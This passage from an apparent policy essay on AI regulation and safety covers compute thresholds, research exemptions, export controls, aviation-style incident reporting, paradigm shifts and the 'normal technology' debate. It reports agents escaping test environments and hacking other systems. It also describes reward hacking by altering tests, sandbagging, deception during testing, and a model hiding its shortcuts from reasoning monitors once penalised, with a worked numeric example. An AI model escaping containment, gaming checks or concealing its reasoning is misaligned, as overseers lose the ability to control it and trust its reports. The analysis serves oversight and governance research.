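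The law does have these gaps, but it is an inference that developers will aim for them. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for producing a highly capable model below the threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and using more computing power when the model runs. These techniques show only that a developer could avoid the rules, and developers have good commercial reasons to use all four regardless of the rules.

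The incentive to avoid the states' rules is probably weak. Their duties mostly concern publishing and reporting, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as large. Few developers would give up a better model to avoid such duties and fines. Companies have more reason to avoid the EU's threshold, because the EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Regulators might not find out if they did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking how much computing power a developer used.

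Legislators know that the thresholds will become outdated, partly because new training methods get more ability from the same computing power. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, and ordered a yearly review of the definitions from 2027. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and suggest matching them to a law's purpose. The EU, for example, gives extra scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. A similar threshold for AI would be a better guide than computing power to how many people depend on a model, though it would reveal little about what the model can do.

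### The EU's exemption for research

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. However, some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

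The escapes are established, but whether the research exemption covers them is still an open legal question. Research is usually exempted because a system can't harm the public until somebody releases it. That assumption fails when an agent breaks out of a test and hacks another company before anyone has released it.

If the lawyers are right, a developer could run its most capable systems internally for months with few duties under the Act. This might encourage developers to delay release and use the systems for their own work in the meantime, but that is an inference, and developers also have a strong commercial incentive to release models. Legislation can also avoid this gap, as in California, which requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state summaries, by default every three months.

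### China's exemption for open-source models

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

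A Chinese company that wanted foreign customers could therefore keep its model at home and sell access online, or it could publish the model. A company that sells access can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers set during training), it can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Publication also helps safety, because outside researchers can inspect the model more closely.

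If the controls made publishing models the easier option, a measure partly meant to prevent misuse could make some misuse harder to stop. Nobody yet knows whether the controls will have that effect. The draft is not final, Chinese developers were publishing models long before it, and the exemption for online access may lead some of them to publish less.

### A supplier that set limits

A government can also change AI risk through what it buys. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

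Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

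The designation gives other developers a reason to set fewer limits on military use, because a supplier that insists on conditions may lose more than one contract. If they do, military AI will increasingly come from companies that set no conditions, even though no law requires this. That would be a structural effect of the sort Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. But no public evidence yet shows that a rival changed its terms because of the case, and some might have offered the same terms without it. The government's worry is also partly reasonable, since any army would hesitate to depend on equipment that its maker could alter during a war. Elected officials may be better placed than a company to decide how an army uses AI, provided that a legislature or court can restrain them.

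### What made regulation work in aviation

Regulation has often reduced risk rather than just moving it elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues point to seat belts, building codes and pesticide controls. The best-documented case is aviation, where regulators helped make flying far safer by spreading better equipment and the lessons from accidents.

Part of the explanation is that people in aviation can safely admit mistakes. US authorities offer limited immunity from enforcement to encourage voluntary reports, and NASA collects confidential reports for the aviation regulator. Airlines also share the regulator's interest in avoiding crashes, which frighten away passengers. Where that interest is weaker, reporting is worse. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

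Aviation also had time to learn, because most failures were small enough to survive and an aircraft type stays in service for decades, so a lesson from one flight applies to thousands of later ones. Stelling and colleagues argue that this may not be possible with AI because some harms could be irreversible, abilities may improve faster than safeguards, and an advanced system might conceal its abilities during testing. Incident reports can still help with AI's smaller failures, which are by far the most common.

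California and New York have copied some of aviation's methods. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California has also gone further towards independent scrutiny with a September 2026 law that sets up a framework for outside assessments of AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

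However, the states' definition of a critical incident leaves out most near misses. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. If an agent escaped and hurt nobody, the incident would usually count only if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and had done so outside a test designed to provoke deception. Under a comparable rule in aviation, a crew that put out a small cockpit fire would not have to report it. California will release only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, which may be too general for other developers to learn from.

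Neither state asks about the people who work alongside the AI. Liu recommends standard reports on where companies deploy automated systems, which tasks the systems take over, and how wages and hours change. An insurance regulator could add the share of the AI's errors that staff catch and use that figure to warn a company before it dismisses its last reviewers.

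## Changes in how AI is built, and the safeguards they undo

An insurance regulator who collected that figure would learn how many mistakes staff catch in the AI systems in use at the time. If developers then found a different way to build AI, the new systems might make mistakes that the same staff would not recognise. Safeguards depend on the technical paradigm, the prevailing way of building AI, with its methods and costs. When the paradigm changes, a background condition can disappear even if companies keep their reviewers and the law stays the same.

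### Artefacts and techniques

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) describes a paradigm as a combination of an artefact and a technique. The artefact is the kind of system, such as an agent that acts, an estimator that classifies or predicts, or an "extender" that adds to a person's abilities. The technique is the method behind it, such as neural networks or logical rules.

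A safety problem can change when the technique changes or when the artefact does. Anyone can follow the branches of a simple decision tree to see why it rejected a loan application, but it is hard to find out why a deep neural network did. Both are the same kind of artefact, an estimator, so the difference comes from the technique. With cars, the artefact changed too. European researchers in the 1980s and 1990s mostly wanted to help drivers avoid collisions, while later projects aimed to replace the driver. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some crashes happened because people mistook an extender, which assists the driver, for an agent, which drives by itself, a mistake that names like "autopilot" encourage.

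They also measured how quickly safety research follows such changes, by sorting about 111,000 documents by technique and artefact. Work on representing knowledge in logical form peaked in the mid-1980s across AI research, but only in the early 1990s among papers that mentioned safety. Agents became prominent in the late 1990s and peaked in safety research a few years later. The delay was typically about five years, though this estimate is rough because only about 1,500 of the documents were research papers on safety and the data end in 2017. A five-year delay would be far more serious now. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in 2024, and within two years agents were doing tasks that take a skilled person a full day.

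### From written rules to agents

Early AI systems followed rules that people wrote by hand. A loan program might refuse anyone below a certain income. Such programs failed mainly in cases nobody had foreseen, such as an applicant with no income and large savings. Building one required programmers and experts in the subject. The main safeguard was that a reviewer could read the rules and trace a wrong answer to one of them.

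Engineers could also use methods from the nuclear industry. A 1975 US study of reactor safety broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller ones, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works only if people can list most of the ways a system might fail. They can do that for a reactor, but not for a general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment.

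When developers began building programs that learned from examples, nobody could read the rules any more. A hospital might train a program on thousands of labelled scans, and the main danger was that these would differ from the scans it was later used on, perhaps because another hospital had a different scanner. Any organisation with enough data could build such a program. Testing replaced inspection as the main safeguard. Since the program had only one job, its developer could hold back 1,000 scans from training and count its errors on them.

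General models trained on text have no single use. They can make mistakes on any subject or help with a crime, and no list of test questions covers everything people might ask. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes how developers therefore search for dangerous behaviour and treat finding none as evidence that the model is safe. Millions of people could use such a model, but training one took so much computing power that only a few companies could do it. Regulators therefore had a small number of large training runs to watch.

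Developers next trained models to reason at length before answering. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the developer reinforces the kinds of text that lead to correct answers. This makes "reward hacking" a central failure, in which the model satisfies the check without doing the task, for example by altering the test its program is meant to pass. The reasoning also gave developers something new to inspect.

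Agents use such models to act over hours or days, and anyone with a subscription can run one. They typically fail by doing something the user never authorised. The safeguards are human approval and limits on what the agent can access. A person can properly check ten steps before approving them but not 10,000, so approval becomes a weaker safeguard as tasks get longer.

Each stage mostly built on the earlier ones rather than replacing them. An agent usually contains a reasoning model, which started as a general model trained on text, so in a single task it can inherit problems from bad data, invent facts and cheat on a test.

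### Computing thresholds

Legal thresholds for training computation fit general text models well, because most of a model's ability came from training. Reasoning models can also do better by using more computation on each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this undermines the thresholds. His rule of thumb is that multiplying computation at the time of use by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training computation by five (10<sup>0.7</sup>).

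Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. By Ord's rule, the model could perform like one trained at the EU's threshold if it used 27 times as much computation per task, and like one trained at California's with about 720 times as much. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, answers at those two levels would cost 27 cents and $7.20.

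Such prices would discourage most users, but they are falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the costs would change as follows:

| Equivalent training computation | Extra computation per task | Cost now | After one year | After two years |
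|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs (EU threshold) | 27 times | 27 cents | 2.1 cents | 0.2 cents |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs (California threshold) | 720 times | $7.20 | 55 cents | 4.3 cents |

The calculation is only a guide. Epoch AI's figure reflects better models as well as cheaper computing, so a company that kept using the same model would save less. The rate also varies a great deal. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a science test of PhD-level questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at a steady rate of 13-fold a year.

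Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop benefiting from extra computation at some point, so a model as old as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Developers have been raising that point, and OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on problems that take people a long time, so extra computation helps more with finding a flaw in software than with giving tactful advice.

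Legislators can't easily count computation at the time of use toward the threshold, because the same model would then fall below it for a customer with simple questions and above it for one with a large budget. Ord says the rules are meant to regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses. He suggests a lower threshold for models whose training lets them benefit from long reasoning, but this would complicate the rules.

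Long reasoning has advantages for safety too. If a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips, so the model's arrival changes society less abruptly. Anyone who stole the model would still have to pay for that computation. Ord also thought the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than employing those people, which would give researchers time to study the systems. That interval could be short. If a system cost 100 times a worker's wage and its cost fell 13-fold each year, it would be as cheap as the worker in about 22 months.

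Ord was writing when developers were reportedly gaining little from larger training runs. If training runs keep growing, the thresholds will still cover the leading models and will mainly miss smaller models just under the cutoff. Lowering the thresholds would cover some of those, so this safeguard has become weaker but is still useful.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps, so a person or another AI system can read those steps and notice a plan to cheat. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes using this method on OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. An AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose to look harmless.

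This safeguard depends on how developers train the model. If they reward only correct final answers, training puts little pressure on the model to hide anything in its reasoning, and the model needs the text as working memory on hard problems. If they also penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model can learn to avoid the penalty either by giving up the bad behaviour or by no longer mentioning it.

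Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning in 90 of them. After its developer penalises such mentions, the model takes 80 shortcuts and mentions 30. Anyone reading the reasoning would see two-thirds fewer shortcuts, but the actual number has fallen by only a fifth, and the number of hidden shortcuts has risen from 10 to 50.

Google described a similar experience in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). After a training run accidentally penalised shortcuts that appeared in a model's reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts much less openly but took a larger share of them without saying so.

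Developers can avoid this by leaving the reasoning alone during training, as Google says it does. They would face a harder choice if someone invented a cheaper or more capable kind of model that passed information between steps as numbers rather than words, leaving no text to read. Checking ten times as much of the reasoning would not help in either case, so a change of method would meet the remedy test for a difference in kind.

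### Forecasting from test scores

Safeguards take time to prepare, so the people preparing them need to predict what AI will be able to do when the safeguards are ready. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, show how quickly such predictions can go wrong. The test puts the player into unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

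Nobody could have inferred this rise from the scores in March. A company that planned its 2027 safeguards then, on the assumption that AI could not cope with unfamiliar situations, would have been wrong within eight months. The same model also scored almost 30 points higher in one setup than in the other. Developers can change the software around a model without training a new one, so a safety test on one setup may understate what the model can do in another.

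METR's measure of progress, the "time horizon", has been steadier. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The best models were at about that level in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

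The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to establish than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62.

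Even experienced forecasters struggle with this. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she wrote a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original prediction. METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the January forecast has held up better than she expected in March.

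Better measurements are becoming expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the present pace, testing models a year later would require tasks ten times longer.

### AI research done by AI

In the next paradigm, AI systems may do most of the work of designing their successors. The main risk would be that a flaw passes from one generation to the next without anyone noticing. Only companies with enormous computing power could work this way, probably with models they had not released. This would weaken an existing safeguard, which is that people design each system and have some time to study it before building the next.

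A simple version of such a loop has already worked. Ord describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. The system played 25,000 games against itself, using a slow search to improve on its initial guess at the best move in each position. DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves the search had chosen, so its initial guesses improved, and the next round of searches started from these better guesses. The loop worked because the rules of Go determine who has won, and most research has no equivalent way to judge results.

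Companies now use AI for much of the programming involved in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, discusses one reason for caution. If engineers spend half their time on code and half on deciding what to build, and every project needs both in fixed proportion, even instant coding could at most double their output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that they are writing more code for each idea, or that AI is speeding up their other work too. If engineers spend as long reviewing code as before, an eightfold increase also means that each line gets an eighth of the attention.

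The fullest outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

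METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

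METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for the assessment, although Salvaggio calls it "commissioned by Anthropic". The assessment's bigger weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress, because it was about to sell shares to the public.

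One of Anthropic's safeguards depends on this uncertain number. Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it already has. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with both views. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

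Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

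A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than saying it builds them alone. His remark and the October report can both be right if research is also getting harder, because a lab might then need more help from AI just to maintain its pace. Still, an interview is weaker evidence of an acceleration than an index is.

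The two companies may differ, and METR's lower figure for the whole industry is consistent with that. The choice of tests also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Salvaggio doubts that these gains will carry over to research. He cites an experiment in which AI agents attempted research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents set up the software well enough but did not take in feedback or abandon approaches that were clearly failing.

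METR's November results support part of this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation, and were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the models' failure to design useful tests in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence about what models will be able to do in 2027.

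The difference between checkable and uncheckable work could be dangerous. If AI speeds up the parts of research that make models more capable, but people still have to design the safety tests, the tests will fall behind. This is an inference from early results, and it would no longer hold if models learned to design good tests.

Faster research also need not lead to an "intelligence explosion", the runaway improvement that Good imagined. Suppose one round of improvement takes 12 months and each round halves the time the next one takes. The rounds then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and they all fit within two years, however many there are. But if every round requires experiments that occupy the available chips for six months, progress speeds up once, to two rounds a year, and stays there. The first two rounds take 12 and 6 months in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart in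 the first year and a half.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he has become only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A doubling of pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain, though a shortage could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. His extrapolation assumes that no bottleneck will appear, though the process has never run this fast.

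### Methods that have lasted

Many safety methods have nevertheless survived earlier changes in how AI is built. Roytburg and Miller trace much of the present field to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that named five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervising systems too complex to check fully, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. The paper predates general text models and uses a cleaning robot as its running example. METR still found reward hacking in GPT-5 nine years later.

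Some problems were studied before they had their current names. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues group the machine-learning problem of unfamiliar conditions with "belief revision" because both require a system to adapt to a new context. Researchers on logical systems had studied belief revision earlier. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) notes that researchers have worked on interpretability in some form since the rise of deep learning. It also counts adversarial attacks, which probe a system with inputs designed to fool it, among the field's main methods. Steinhardt observed that the weakness these attacks exploit has also persisted.

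Robotics is perhaps the clearest example. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes three generations of safety work. Engineers first analysed the hazards of industrial robots and added backup systems. When robots began to work beside people, engineers also limited how hard the robots could press. For robots that run on modern AI, engineers are adding methods such as monitoring the robot's behaviour as it works. The newer methods have not replaced the older ones, because a heavy arm can crush a hand whatever software controls it.

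Even the nuclear industry's methods can be adapted to AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a version by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors trace possible harms forwards from a system's abilities and backwards from the damage. The assessors then assign broad levels of risk instead of exact probabilities.

In most of these cases, developers can reuse the method on a new model but can't rely on the old results. They can try to fool the new model in the same way as the old one, but they have to repeat the test because last year's pass provides little evidence about this year's model. Physical limits and restricted permissions are the most durable safeguards because they work regardless of how a system makes its decisions. Reading a model's reasoning is much more fragile because it relies on a by-product of one way of training.

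Developers can at least state which paradigm their safeguards assume, so that readers know which assumptions to check first if a different kind of AI replaces it. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues say they assume that learning and search will remain the main sources of AI's abilities, and that more computing power, more data and better algorithms will keep producing gains. They also favour measures that a developer could put in place at any time, in case progress is faster than expected.

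## Continuity: the case that AI is a normal technology

If many safety methods can still work when developers change how they build AI, perhaps society's other ways of coping with new technology can work for AI too. In the best-known case for this view, *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Both transformed society, but it took decades, and people stayed in control of them.

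Like the argument in premises, this view is about the relationship between technology and society. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will change that relationship a great deal, but they expect the change to be slow and familiar from earlier technologies. An insurer might still dismiss its reviewers, but regulators, courts and competitors would have years to notice the results and respond.

"Normal" here does not mean minor or predictable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) points out that AI companions and chatbots that feed delusions took most observers by surprise, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had predicted, has not materialised. It also says "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects to the word "normal" because a society debating whether its AI workers were conscious and deserved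 rights would hardly be living with a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe only what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance could therefore accept the whole forecast and still disagree with them about what governments should do.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages of AI progress that people often conflate: researchers invent methods, such as large language models; companies turn those methods into applications; and people and organisations adopt the applications. Most benefits and harms come only with adoption, so a laboratory breakthrough changes little by itself.

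AI methods can improve quickly, but improving them takes chips, money and original ideas. AI researchers have often concentrated on popular ideas, and neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Chu and Evans's study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

Applications develop more slowly because they have to work in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, with better software allowing more realistic driving and so producing better data. That loop took more than two decades because unreliable software can't safely be tested on public roads millions of times. Many AI products also face a gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably. Few people would use a food delivery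 app that worked 80% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

Adoption is usually the slowest step, because organisations have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

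AI adoption can lag by decades where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

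An example shows why people who see AI as a normal technology worry little about the speed of research. Suppose a new method takes one year to invent, four years to turn into products and 15 years to spread, for a total of 20 years. If AI made invention instantaneous, the total would fall only to 19 years. But if AI also halved the time for the other two stages, it would fall to nine and a half. The view therefore depends on AI being much less help with building products and reorganising companies than with research.

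### People as supervisors

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more capable than it was in 2025 and a growing share of human work consists of controlling it. They think talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, although human biology has hardly changed. They see AI as another such tool and think the useful comparison is between people with AI and people without it.

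Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving every decision. They expect that requiring such approval would either turn into rubber-stamping, as it did for the caseworker with 48 drafts to check, or lose out to a cheaper, less safe competitor. They also would not leave safety decisions to the AI itself. They expect companies to develop methods between these extremes. One method, already used in ordinary computer security, is to give each program only the access it needs.

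"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies will want to keep AI under human control because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. That is plausible when the errors harm the company, but much less so when they harm customers or strangers. In those cases, the argument depends on regulation.

### Accidents and arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that competition can lead companies to neglect safety, as it did in American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. In each case, they argue, companies made other people bear the cost of poor safety, and the race ended when regulation made the companies bear it themselves.

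Narayanan and Kapoor see self-driving cars as a case where carelessness is already proving bad for business. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the market. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had earlier used the Uber crash to show how competition encourages carelessness. Both points are right, but the market correction came only after the pedestrian's death, and a market can correct carelessness only if the market itself survives the harm.

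Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a counterexample. People can usually tell when a car has caused a crash, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to society, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor write that some uses of AI will resemble cars and others social media. Gradual disempowerment would be more like social media, because no single event would show that people were losing influence.

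Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race each other towards unsafe adoption, since the country that adopts AI carelessly suffers most of the accidents. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race, unlike nuclear weapons. But they exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures. That leaves out the scenario in which AI undermines nuclear deterrence, the clearest of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risks.

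### Misuse and misalignment

To prevent misuse, many developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this defence inherently weak, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesperson or a fraudster. They would rely mainly on defences at the point of attack, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training. These already stop many human fraudsters, and companies can strengthen them against AI. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

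"AI as Normal Technology" starts its argument about misalignment with a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down. An AI system would have to pass many such small tests before anyone gave it enough power to turn the Earth into paperclips.

This is a good argument against the worry that a machine will take every instruction literally, but it is weaker against the worry that one will behave well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, though an important one. They note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

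Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They think it is like the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on choices that nobody has yet made.

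*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical essay, replies that AI risk is more like nuclear war than an asteroid strike, because it depends on how billions of people use AI. This seems right for the risk as a whole, though research could still settle narrower questions, such as whether a particular training method produces deception. Even a risk like an asteroid strike can justify preparation, especially if measurements of the risk might arrive too late.

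Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of such risks. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38%. A good track record would not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good, except that one never gives any event less than a 1% chance. If the two predicted different events, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

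Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give priority to large risks that they consider better established, including entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. These risks arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests, as factory owners used machines during the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor say their priorities roughly follow Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. This puts them closer to people who fear accumulated harm than the word "normal" suggests.

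"AI as Normal Technology" holds that risks arise mainly when organisations deploy AI, not while companies develop it. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 are a counterexample, because they harmed another company before any customer had adopted them. The damage was limited, but the agents had not gone through the gradual process of earning trust that the paper's argument against the paperclip scenario relies on.

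### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning able to withstand and recover from harm, than restrict access to AI. They defended this preference in May 2026 after the journalist Derek Thompson challenged them. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) praised their original essay and agreed that the economy looked normal so far. But he thought AI's risks might not be normal, because new abilities can surprise even the developers, and that such risks could justify extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

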